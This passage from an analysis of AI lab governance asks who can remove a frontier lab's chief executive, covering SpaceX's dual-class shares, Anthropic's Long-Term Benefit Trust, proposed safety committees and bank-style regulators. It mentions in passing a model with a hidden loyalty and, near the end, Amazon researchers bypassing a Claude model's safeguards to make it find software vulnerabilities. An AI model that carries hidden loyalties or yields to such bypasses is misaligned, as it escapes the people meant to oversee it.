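A month before that date, three officials responsible for public pension funds wrote to Musk and two of his executives: Mark Levine, the comptroller of New York City; Thomas DiNapoli, the comptroller of New York State; and Marcie Frost, the head of the California pension fund CalPERS. Their funds manage more than $1 trillion. *Letter to SpaceX re* (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, 2026) responds to press reports about a draft of the company's filing, so the letter's description and figures predate the public version.

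According to those reports, SpaceX would have Class A shares for the public, with one vote each, and Class B shares for Musk and a small group of insiders, with ten votes each. The officials expected Musk to hold about 79 percent of the votes with about 42 percent of the equity. Only a vote of the Class B holders could remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Since he controls those votes, the officials called him "essentially" unfireable "without his own consent".

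SpaceX's reported rule goes well beyond ordinary founder control. A founder with most of the votes can replace a board that dismisses him, but the dismissal takes effect first. Under the SpaceX rule, a board vote to dismiss Musk would have no effect, even if every other director supported it.

The rule could also protect Musk after he lost control of the company as a whole, because it depends on his portion of the Class B shares. If Class B shrank to 5 percent of all SpaceX shares and Musk owned 60 percent of it, he would have 3 percent of the equity and about 21 percent of the total votes. Yet if a simple majority of Class B decides, nobody could remove him without his agreement. A pay award that SpaceX's board reportedly approved in January 2026 could strengthen his position further by giving him up to 200 million more Class B shares if the company reaches a valuation of $7.5 trillion and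 establishes a colony of a million people on Mars.

If Musk were unconscious, the power to remove him would pass to whoever could legally vote his shares, such as a trustee or guardian. Unless SpaceX's rules make an exception for incapacity, the board would have to wait for that person to act, and a relative or business associate in that role might have reasons to delay.

The pension officials also objected to other limits SpaceX would place on challenges to Musk. As a "controlled company", it would not need a majority of independent directors or independent committees on pay and nominations. Stockholders would have to take claims under federal securities law to private arbitration. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, which lets public companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3 percent for stockholders who want to sue on the company's behalf. At the reported $1.25 trillion valuation of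 SpaceX and xAI together, 3 percent comes to $37.5 billion. These funds cannot easily sell their shares instead, because they track broad market indexes and would have to hold SpaceX once it joined them.

Levine and colleagues asked SpaceX to drop any rule that requires a person's consent to their own removal. They also wanted a majority of independent directors, a chairman other than the chief executive, and either one vote per share or an end to shares with extra votes within seven years of the listing. They object as investors, over pay, lawsuits and share value, and their letter contains little about AI. But the same removal rule would apply if Musk were accused of misusing an AI model.

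### Meta and Google DeepMind

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is founder, chief executive and chairman, and shares with extra votes give him a majority of the vote. Levine and colleagues consider SpaceX's reported terms more restrictive than Meta's. Meta's board can still formally dismiss Zuckerberg, and he could reverse the decision only afterwards, by replacing the directors with others who would rehire him.

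If the chief is dangerous, an interval of a few days might let an interim replacement cut off the chief's access to the models, preserve the records and tell the authorities what the board had found. The directors might not get even that long, depending on how quickly the company's rules allow its controlling stockholder to act. They would also know beforehand that they were likely to lose their seats, and that Zuckerberg's votes had put them there. A board in that position will probably act only in an extreme case.

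On paper, Google DeepMind's chief is the easiest lab head to remove, because the lab belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's management can replace the head of the lab much as it would replace the head of any other division, without a stockholder vote or a public fight over control. Alphabet also has its own staff and its own view of what the lab is doing, which an independent board usually lacks.

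But a parent company only helps if the danger comes from the head of the lab. Alphabet's chief executive can give the head of Google DeepMind orders, and Alphabet also has shares with extra votes. If the person misusing the models were at the top of Alphabet, the head of Google DeepMind would be a subordinate with something to lose, and the question of who can remove the chief would then apply to Alphabet. The same is true of xAI, where Musk's power to dismiss anyone he put in charge of the lab would not restrain Musk himself.

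### The case for founder control

There is a serious argument for letting founders keep this much power. A lab that delays a profitable model for safety reasons loses money immediately, while most of the benefit goes to people who own no shares. Investors who want returns in the next year or two may vote out a chief executive who does this repeatedly. A founder with a majority of the votes can take the loss and keep the job. The same votes can stop a hostile buyer from acquiring the lab and abandoning its mission. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for its nonprofit, partly to fend off a takeover by Musk.

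Voting control protects a founder who loses interest in safety, or never cared much about it, as much as one who is devoted to it. No one else can tell the company that the mission has changed. Any trigger can make two errors, false removal and missed removal. Founder control almost rules out the first, but the second occurs every time a dangerous founder declines to step down.

The pension officials' seven-year limit is a reasonable compromise for an ordinary company but a long time for a frontier lab. OpenAI created its first for-profit subsidiary in 2019, only seven years before SpaceX's listing.

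A lab can protect its mission from investors and still let its board dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's Class N stock keeps Microsoft and the other stockholders from choosing the directors, who can dismiss Altman by majority vote. SpaceX's reported rule also protects against investors, but it makes the chief's removal depend on his own vote. The argument about short-term investors therefore supports something like Class N stock or Anthropic's trust, but not SpaceX's rule. The remaining argument for that rule is that the founder's judgment is better than any board's. That may have been true of rockets, but it is a lot to assume about someone whose own conduct is in question.

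Not For Private Gain observes that if the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, the main effect of Class N stock is to strengthen them against large investors such as Microsoft. The directors would then be hard for anyone to replace and would not want to challenge the chief executive.

### Safety committees by law

Law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that states change their corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. They studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and concluded that the governance structures the labs had designed for themselves had not settled the conflict over safety. Their main evidence includes the departures from OpenAI in 2024, when the two leaders of its team on controlling highly capable AI resigned within months of Altman's return.

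Fan and Nguyen model their proposed safety committee on the audit committee that listed companies already have. An audit committee oversees the financial statements, approves the outside auditors' work and handles whistleblower complaints about the accounts. The safety committee would have a similar responsibility for safety audits. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts on AI safety. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association could keep a public list of candidates. They accept that the committee would cost young companies money, but think the danger justifies it.

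Such a committee could give a board much better evidence about its chief. OpenAI's directors in 2023 relied on screenshots from one executive and never checked most of them. Three experts with the right to commission an audit and hear complaints directly could have done far better, and the chief could not have kept the results from them.

The proposal does not let the committee remove anyone, though. The committee would hold three of the board's nine seats, so if the other six members backed the chief executive, it could only object. A legislature could fix this by letting the committee suspend the chief executive briefly while the full board examined the evidence.

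A larger weakness is that when the founder is the controlling stockholder, he elects the three directors. Tests of independence are usually based on whether a director works for the company or does business with it, so a founder can find three respected experts who pass those tests and share his views. He can also decline to re-elect any director who turns against him. Having the venture capital industry keep the list adds another interested party, since its members have money in the labs.

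Companies can also leave a state whose law they dislike. Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay package, and SpaceX is now a Texas company too. If only Delaware required a safety committee, the requirement would bind only the labs that stayed incorporated there. A federal rule would be harder to avoid, but to be effective it would need to cover controlled companies. Such companies can be exempt from rules on independent directors, and SpaceX planned to use those exemptions.

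Delaware's protection for directors elected by a single class of stock would help here. A lab could create a class of stock solely to elect the safety directors, and give it to someone other than the founder. The chief executive could still outvote the safety directors but could not easily replace them. The founder would have to agree to this in advance, unless the law required it.

### A protected branch inside the lab

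Caputo thinks a committee of directors is not enough, because it knows only what the staff report to it. He proposes protecting the staff, using independent agencies in the American government as a model. The leaders of the Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. The Fed also funds itself from interest on government securities, so Congress cannot restrict its budget.

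Caputo would give similar protection to OpenAI's preparedness team and its Safety Advisory Group. Both would report directly to the board, which would have to ratify appointments to them, and the chief executive could no longer dismiss members at will. A separate fund, independent of the company's growth, would pay for their work so that nobody's salary depended on approving the next model.

This would give the chief less control over what the directors learn about him. He would have to show cause to dismiss a tester, and trying to dismiss one without cause would itself be a warning. The branch would supply evidence to the people who vote on the chief's job, but would not vote itself.

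Caputo concedes that protected teams would slow decisions and use money that could go into useful products. American courts have become less willing to accept agencies that the president cannot control, largely for the same reasons. Caputo replies that a lab, unlike a government, has a conflict between making money and protecting everyone else, and adds that labs would still need outside regulation.

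The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team suggests one addition to his plan. A rule against dismissing individual members would not stop management from dissolving their team, moving its work elsewhere or leaving vacancies open. The rule would have to protect the team's existence, budget and access to models as well as its members' jobs, and require the board's consent to change any of these.

Both proposals depend on who controls the board. They could work at OpenAI, where Altman is one of about 11 directors on the Foundation's board and cannot replace the others. Those directors could adopt Caputo's protections and give their existing committee the power to suspend the chief executive. SpaceX's directors could adopt the same rules, but Musk could elect a new board to repeal them if he has the votes the pension officials expected him to have.

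## Can an outside trust do it?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic, chooses most of the company's directors, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and do not manage it. The trust is a mission body, a trust or foundation that holds power over a company to protect its stated public purpose.

Amodei described this power in a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, when asked why the American government would not take over a company with such powerful technology. He said the technology scared him in the hands of either companies or the government. As part of a middle course, he pointed to the trust, which can appoint and remove a majority of the directors and through them remove him, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*.

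His account of the trust's powers is accurate but incomplete. Whether the trustees could carry out a dismissal depends on who holds the board seats at the time, on agreements that Anthropic had not published by early October 2026, and on how easily his co-founders could end the trust in response.

### Who votes on what

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. It now has five classes of stock, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote. The table draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, and on *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which describes the final prospectus.

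| Class | Holder | Vote | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 percent of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | The remaining 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
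| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

Accounts of how many directors the trust chooses differ mainly because the number has changed. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written in 2023 by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, says it would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. The board later grew to seven directors, of whom the trust could choose four, and the final prospectus keeps that number at four.

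Zinner reports that one of those four seats requires additional approval. If that approval must come from someone outside the trust, and that person withholds it, the trustees can fill only three seats, which is not a majority.

The trust also leaves seats empty. Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the trustees appointed, resigned in May 2026, and nobody had replaced him by October 7, according to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three trust directors and three others. According to loops, the trust directors are Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, though loops inferred Liddell's seat by elimination. The law scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, instead counted Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and Anthropic's president, among the trust's directors in April, and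 Liddell among those elected by stockholders. The difference matters in a dispute over her brother, because the trustees can replace only directors in the trust's seats.

The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes, more than all public investors combined, and selling more stock does not dilute it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the share's owners as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, is not in the group (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

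If no majority of the seven founders agrees on how to vote the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share lapses once the founders' company has been down to fewer than three of them for 90 days. Five founders would have to leave first. The trust's Class T share never expires.

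Class F therefore protects Amodei only while enough of his co-founders support him. If each of the seven founders has one vote, he and his sister need two more votes to direct the share. If four of the other five turned against him, they could use the share to take away his board seat. If the founders deadlocked, public investors would in effect choose the three directors.

Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4 percent, but neither can vote those shares to bring back a dismissed chief.

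### From the trustees to a dismissal

If Anthropic's trustees concluded that Amodei must be removed, they would have to act through the board, because Anthropic gives them no authority over daily management or strategy.

The trustees must first agree. The trust has five positions, and one was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The four trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They appoint new trustees by majority vote. If the same rule governs their decisions about directors, three of the four have to agree, and an even split leaves the board unchanged.

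The trustees would have to get most of their evidence from Anthropic. Morley and colleagues describe an agreement that lets the trustees request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. A chief executive under investigation would have an interest in reading those exceptions broadly, and his subordinates would answer the trustees' requests.

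If the four trust directors already want to dismiss Amodei, the trustees need to do nothing more. Otherwise, the trustees have to replace any who don't. Fried and Reiter say Anthropic's charter appears to let the trust remove its own directors at any time, with or without cause, but they warn that the trust agreement might restrict this. A separate voting agreement might also restrict how the trust appoints directors, as loops points out. Either restriction could stop a removal at this stage, and outsiders could not check for either in October because both agreements were still private.

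The vacancy then matters because four trust directors out of seven are a quorum by themselves and can outvote everyone else. With only three, the motion ties and fails if the other three directors, including Amodei, all vote to keep him. If he abstains or the company's rules exclude him, the motion passes by three votes to two. But if a quorum is four of the seven seats, he and the other two could also prevent the vote by staying away. A trust needs to keep all its seats filled to have a usable power of removal, and this one left a seat empty for more than four months.

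Before the listing, Anthropic's charter also let the chief executive break tied board votes if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. He would clearly have a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal. It is less clear whether he would have one in votes on whether to hire outside investigators or when to hold the next meeting, and breaking ties on those questions could let him delay the dismissal vote. If the charter still gives him this power after the listing, Anthropic should suspend it as soon as a director formally proposes dismissing him.

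An older obstacle seems to be gone. Under the charter that Fried and Reiter examined, certain decisions could require either the consent of a particular director chosen by investors or the support of at least 61 percent of the board. On a board of seven, that meant five directors, one more than the trust appoints. A private agreement with investors listed these decisions, so outsiders didn't know whether they included dismissing the chief executive. loops found that the rule was no longer in the charter after Anthropic amended it in September 2026.

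The directors would then need a successor. Anthropic is better prepared for this than OpenAI was in 2023, because its senior executives already report to Daniela Amodei, who reports to the board. Dario Amodei told Bloomberg that he directly supervises only his chief of staff (Paul, 2026, *Amodei reveals world's most-valuable AI startup's leadership reports to his sister*). The company could probably keep operating on the day he left.

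The obvious successor is his sister, who also chairs the board and co-owns the founders' share. If he were incapacitated, promoting her might be the quickest and least disruptive choice. If the directors thought he was dangerous, they would have to ask whether she had known what he was doing and whether he would still direct the lab through her. The reporting lines also make "chief" harder to define, because a trigger that covered only the person with the title of chief executive would miss someone else who was running the company.

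Amodei could also keep his board seat, because the founders hold a majority in the general vote that fills the three seats the trust does not control.

### Who can end the trustees' power

Anthropic chose the first five trustees in 2023, and the trustees have chosen their successors since then. Each trustee serves a one-year term, renewable without limit, so the others can drop a colleague by not reappointing them. Only Shah remains from the original five, who included Paul Christiano.

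The chief can give his views on these appointments but has no reported veto. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees. According to the final prospectus, they must give advance notice to the board's nominating committee. That warns the chief if the trustees are about to add someone who might vote against him, and gives him time to lobby.

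Anthropic can go to court to enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. A supermajority of stockholders can go much further and rewrite the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this power a "failsafe" and say that the required supermajority grows over time, because commitment to the mission matters more as the technology becomes more powerful.

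Some reports say stockholders need an 85 percent supermajority to override the trust, but that figure is unconfirmed. The trust's lawyers gave no figure in 2023, and Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic did not reveal the threshold. In the pre-listing charter, loops found a clause for converting Class T shares with the trust's agreement but none that would let stockholders override the trust, and inferred that the override power must be in the trust agreement.

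Who could reach such a threshold depends on whether the founders' Class F votes count toward it. If they do, public investors, with only 49.9 percent of the vote, cannot end the trust without the founders. The founders, starting from 50.1 percent, would need another 34.9 points to reach 85 percent. That is about 70 percent of the Class A votes, some of which they already own.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, draws the starker conclusion from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The share structure makes this plausible. Anthropic created Class E for employees when it listed, and Popular AI describes its votes as covering specified protections. A rule that required the consent of both the founders and the employees would fit that description. But the claim alone does not establish what proportion of employees would have to agree, or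 whether Class A holders would also have a say.

If Mowshowitz is right, the people who could end the trust are the ones most likely to side with Amodei. The staff revolt at OpenAI worked only because the directors gave way. At Anthropic, staff revolting on that scale with the founders' support could legally remove the trustees' powers. The trustees might still remove Amodei if they acted first and the vote to overrule them took time to organise. They would also succeed if four of the co-founders agreed with them.

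### The case that the trust is too weak

The usual criticism of mission bodies is that they do too little, which Fried and Reiter attribute to incentives. A company can pay its managers according to profit, but it has no comparable way to reward trustees for benefiting humanity. The trustees also face investors, business partners, founders and employees with stock, all of whom lose money if the company gives up a profitable project.

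Anthropic's finances add to that pressure. The company has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with roughly $71 billion due within a year. Its contracts give suppliers rights over when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Still, trustees thinking of dismissing the chief executive would have to consider how lenders and customers would react, much as OpenAI's directors had to contend with Microsoft.

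Short of a dismissal, the trust also has fewer ways to act than the OpenAI Foundation, whose safety committee can halt a release. Fried and Reiter found that Anthropic's trustees have no comparable veto over safety decisions. The trustees are entitled to five days' notice of certain major transactions, and loops adds that the company has to tell them before it transfers a sufficiently capable model. Otherwise, they act mainly by giving advice and choosing directors. A trustee worried about one unsafe project has to decide whether it justifies changing the board.

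Mowshowitz calls the trust a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and its membership supports that description. The four current trustees have experience in global health, national security, economics and physics, but unlike Christiano, none is known mainly for AI safety research. Their experience should be enough to judge whether a chief executive had lied to the board or become too ill to work. It would help less if the chief executive denied that a model had a hidden loyalty and the trustees had to assess the technical evidence.

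However, trustees who can replace directors may get their way in private, so the lack of a public clash with Amodei is not good evidence that they are weak. They are also more separate from management than the OpenAI Foundation's directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board. In April 2026, none of the trust's directors was a trustee. If the board becomes too close to the chief executive, the trustees, who do not work with him every day, can still replace most of it.

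The listing weakened the trust relative to the founders. Public investors might once have outvoted the founders on three board seats, but now they cannot. Anthropic is also a "controlled company", like SpaceX, and can claim similar exemptions. Mowshowitz expects the founders largely to run Anthropic indefinitely, with the trust taking over only once enough of them have left. If he is right, the trustees would have the most freedom to dismiss a chief executive after the one the founders are most likely to defend has left.

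### The case that it is too strong

Fried and Reiter worry that mission bodies may also do too much. They call the people who run these bodies "self-appointed mission guardians", who choose their own successors, can override investors, and answer to nobody else. The guardians may harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", and their main example is an ice cream company.

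When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave a board of independent directors in charge of the brand's social mission. The directors picked their own successors. Unilever kept control of operations and finance. The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about 20 years.

In July 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Opponents began boycotts, and seven American states sold nearly $1 billion of Unilever holdings from their pension funds. Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Unilever has hundreds of brands, so a fall that large may have had other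 causes too.

The directors did not get what they wanted either. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later replaced Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, and Ben & Jerry's accused it of punishing him for supporting the brand's activism. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as Magnum. Magnum then declared Mittal ineligible to remain on the board, alleging serious misconduct. Ben Cohen, one of the brand's founders, said that Magnum was dismantling the board it claimed to be protecting (CFO Brew, 2026).

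Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the failed dismissal of Altman, which nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors. Fried told Gioino that the attempt to increase safety seemed to have reduced it. Sutskever and Murati did not give mission guardians power over the companies they later founded.

These two cases are weaker evidence against guardians than Fried and Reiter suggest. Ben & Jerry's directors failed because Unilever kept the power to give away the licence and replace the chief executive. The directors could contest Unilever's decisions but not overturn them, which is as much an argument for giving guardians more power as for giving them less. WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety had not prompted the dismissal at OpenAI, and a board elected by ordinary stockholders could also have acted without a succession plan. Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness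 in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

Other mission bodies have controlled large companies without comparable trouble. The Hershey Trust holds about 80 percent of the votes at the chocolate maker and appoints its directors, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the stockholder-elected directors at the Danish drug company. Fried and Reiter do not find this reassuring, because both bodies rely on their company's profits, to fund a school and medical research respectively, and so have interests close to the investors'. Anthropic's trustees may have to dismiss a chief executive for making money in a dangerous way, and neither Hershey nor Novo Nordisk offers a precedent for that.

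Fried and Reiter's preferred remedy is the stockholders' power to end the trust, which they call a "kill switch". They expect it to work mainly as a threat, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will drop a plan that most investors find unreasonable. Investors would hesitate to use the switch when humanity was actually at risk, for fear of public anger or government intervention. Fried acknowledges that nobody has tested the arrangement under pressure.

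That reasoning works best for a public and easily understood danger. If the trustees acted on confidential evidence that the chief executive was misusing a model, investors would see a successful chief executive dismissed for reasons they could not examine, and many would probably think the dismissal unreasonable. The trustees could show the evidence to a few large investors under a duty of confidence, but the largest, Amazon and Google, hold stock without general votes.

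Fried and Reiter also wrote before the founders received their Class F share. They noted that the founders' stakes could make it harder for other investors to use the switch, and expected new share sales to dilute those stakes. The listing instead gave the founders a permanent majority of the general vote while Class F lasts. If those votes count toward ending the trust, investors can no longer use the switch to restrain trustees who have gone too far, and the chief and his co-founders can use it to restrain the trustees who are supposed to be able to dismiss him.

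Investors have a fair claim to some way of ending a trust that could cost them everything, and trustees who choose their own successors could become foolish or corrupt. Anthropic could exclude the votes of the chief executive and the chief executive's relatives from any decision to end the trust, and bar such a decision for a fixed period after the trustees or their directors move to dismiss the chief executive. Investors could still end the trust, but the founders could not use that power to stop a removal already under way.

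## Should a regulator be able to remove a lab's chief?

Founders or investors can sometimes rewrite the company documents that give a board or trust its power over a chief. A regulator's power comes from a statute, so a chief with most of the votes in the company cannot cancel it. Bank regulators in the United States can already remove bankers for misconduct, and those in Britain and the euro area can also decide who may run a bank in the first place.

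### How American regulators remove bankers

Section 1818(e) of the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* sets a three-part test for removing a banker, and the regulator must establish every part. First, the banker must have done something wrong, such as breaking a law or a written agreement with the regulator, engaging in an "unsafe or unsound practice", or breaching a fiduciary duty (the duty to act loyally and carefully for the bank). Second, because of the misconduct, the bank must have suffered damage or be likely to suffer it, its depositors' interests must have been harmed or be at risk of harm, or the banker must have gained. Third, the banker must have been personally dishonest or have shown willful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

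The requirement of dishonesty or disregard protects managers who make honest mistakes, even ruinous ones. A probable loss is enough to meet the requirement of harm, so a regulator can act before a bank loses any money, but only against someone who has already misbehaved.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, says the power covers directors, officers, employees and controlling shareholders (OCC, 2025). The regulator first serves a written notice that sets out the facts. If it decides that the bank or its depositors need protection in the meantime, it can suspend the banker at once, before any hearing. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, tells its staff that suspension is for extreme cases, such as an immediate threat to a bank. Bankers can contest both the notice and the suspension,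 and a later section describes the timetable.

While the order lasts, a banker removed this way may not take part in running any insured bank, credit union or farm lender unless the regulators concerned agree in writing. The banker also may not vote for a bank's directors or solicit other people's votes.

Both restrictions would matter at an AI lab, and no board or trust can impose either one. An industry-wide ban that covered Microsoft's AI work would have made its 2023 job offer to Sam Altman unlawful. The ban on voting would stop a controlling stockholder such as Mark Zuckerberg from electing a new board that would reinstate him.

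Bank regulators use the power often. The OCC's *Key Data & Statistics* lists 40 removal or prohibition orders among 90 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2025. The FDIC issued 15 such orders across five months. Orrick's *FDIC publishes enforcement actions from September 2025* (2025) lists five for that month, and the law firm's later summaries list two each for November 2025 and January 2026. The FDIC's own lists have five for October 2025 and one for February 2026.

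If those months are typical, the two agencies issue about 76 orders a year. The industry had more than 4,300 banks at the end of 2025, according to American Banker's *Banks close 2025 with strong profits, higher lending*. At the same rate per company, a group of six AI labs would receive one order roughly every nine years. This is only a rough guide because labs are much larger than most banks, but a regulator of labs would still get little practice issuing orders.

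The figures are also weak evidence about chiefs, because they include other bank employees. According to GRC Report's *OCC’s September Enforcement Actions Put the Spotlight on Bank Staff Misconduct*, the OCC banned five former bank employees in September 2025 for fraud, theft and misappropriation, and two of them had stolen more than $40,000 from cash machines. The agencies count removals and bans together, so their totals do not show how many people were still in their jobs when the agencies acted.

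Some chiefs do appear on the lists of people barred from banking. RegReport's *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement* (2026) names Danny Seibel, the former president and chief executive of the First National Bank of Lindsay in Oklahoma, who agreed to a ban in June 2026. His bank had failed in October 2024, so the ban came too late to save it. Cases like this are good evidence that regulators can keep dishonest bankers from returning, but much weaker evidence that a regulator could remove a powerful chief while the company was thriving.

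### Approval before the job

In Britain, nobody may become chief executive of a bank until the regulators have approved the appointment. They may approve it only if they are satisfied that the candidate is "fit and proper", which they judge by looking at honesty, competence and personal finances. They can attach conditions or a time limit to the approval, and withdraw it later if they decide that the person is no longer fit. Banks must also check at least once a year whether their senior managers still deserve approval, and tell the regulator if they find a reason for doubt.

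In the euro area, the European Central Bank vets the directors of the largest banks. It considers their experience, reputation and conflicts of interest, whether they have enough time for the job, and whether the board as a whole has the right mix of skills. It can remove a member of a bank's management body at any time if that person no longer meets the requirements.

The case of Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, shows how far the British test differs from the American one. In 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority banned him from senior roles in finance because he had recklessly approved a letter that misled it about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. His lack of integrity was enough for a ban, so the authority did not have to prove that the letter had cost Barclays or its depositors anything. The investigation had already led to Staley's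 departure from the bank in 2021, after he and the board saw its preliminary findings.

Requiring a licence to lead an AI lab would let a regulator judge a chief before anything had gone wrong. It would also shift the burden of proof from the regulator to the candidate. To remove a sitting chief, a regulator has to make the case, and the chief keeps the job if the evidence is inconclusive. The same evidence could be a reason to refuse a licence, because a candidate has to satisfy the regulator.

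The evidence in the dispute over Altman could lead to opposite results under the two systems. A regulator with the burden of proof might well have agreed with the law firm WilmerHale that his conduct did not require removal, and left him in office. A regulator deciding whether to license him could have accepted all of WilmerHale's published findings and still had doubts about his candor.

A licence would reduce missed removals but increase false ones. Candidates can show a clean record and relevant experience, but they cannot prove that they will never misuse a powerful model. An official who wanted to avoid blame would therefore have a reason to refuse anyone controversial.

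A licensing law would also have to deal with the chiefs already in office. When Britain introduced its current system for bankers in 2016, it carried over managers whom the regulators had approved under the previous one, but no lab chief has ever gone through such a check. A new law could exempt the current chiefs, though they are the people it would most need to cover. Or it could make each of them apply, and refusing one would then amount to removal without any finding of misconduct. The law would also need to decide who needs a license by their job and not just their title, or it would miss people like Daniela Amodei, to whom Anthropic's senior executives report.

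### What the law allows now

The main AI laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China regulate companies and their models. None requires a lab's chief to hold a licence or expressly gives a regulator the power to dismiss the chief.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. These summaries could give officials an early sign of misuse by a chief, although the chief's own company writes them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the company.

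The EU AI Act gives the European Commission more control over the product. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and require its developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under these rules, a lab could lose the European market and pay a large fine while its chief kept the job.

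Britain has no dedicated AI statute, and its AI Security Institute depends on the labs' cooperation to test their models. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let officials order a company to suspend a service.

More general laws can bar a chief from office, but on grounds that have little to do with AI safety. China's Personal Information Protection Law lets regulators ban the people responsible for a grave violation from senior management for a period. British courts can disqualify an unfit company director for up to 15 years. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can seek to bar someone who has committed securities fraud from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

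In September 2018, the Securities and Exchange Commission sought to bar Elon Musk from serving as an officer or director of any public company, over his posts about taking Tesla private. He settled within days, giving up Tesla's chairmanship for three years and paying $20 million, but he remained chief executive. Anthropic and SpaceX are now public companies, so a chief of either who lied to investors about a model's dangers could face such a bar, though one who secretly misused a model without deceiving investors might not. OpenAI has delayed its listing, so an order that applied only to public companies would not stop Sam Altman from running it.

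The newest American rules are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports and makes sure problems get fixed. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

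Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Dario Amodei called it only "a start". The article also mentions the possibility of later laws or regulations.

In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the January date. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

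The accord could improve the evidence about a chief without giving anyone new power over the chief. Suppose an auditor discovers that a chief has demanded an unmonitored copy of a model. The auditor reports it to the board committee, but whether the chief stays still depends on who controls the board.

### The order to withdraw two models

The American government has shown that it can act quickly against a lab. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but left Amodei in charge.

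The case began when researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards so that the model would identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon alerted the administration. On June 12, at Trump's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Amodei and told him that Anthropic had to fix the problem fast and would receive a letter. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei called back that night after realising the letter would take the models offline, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal.

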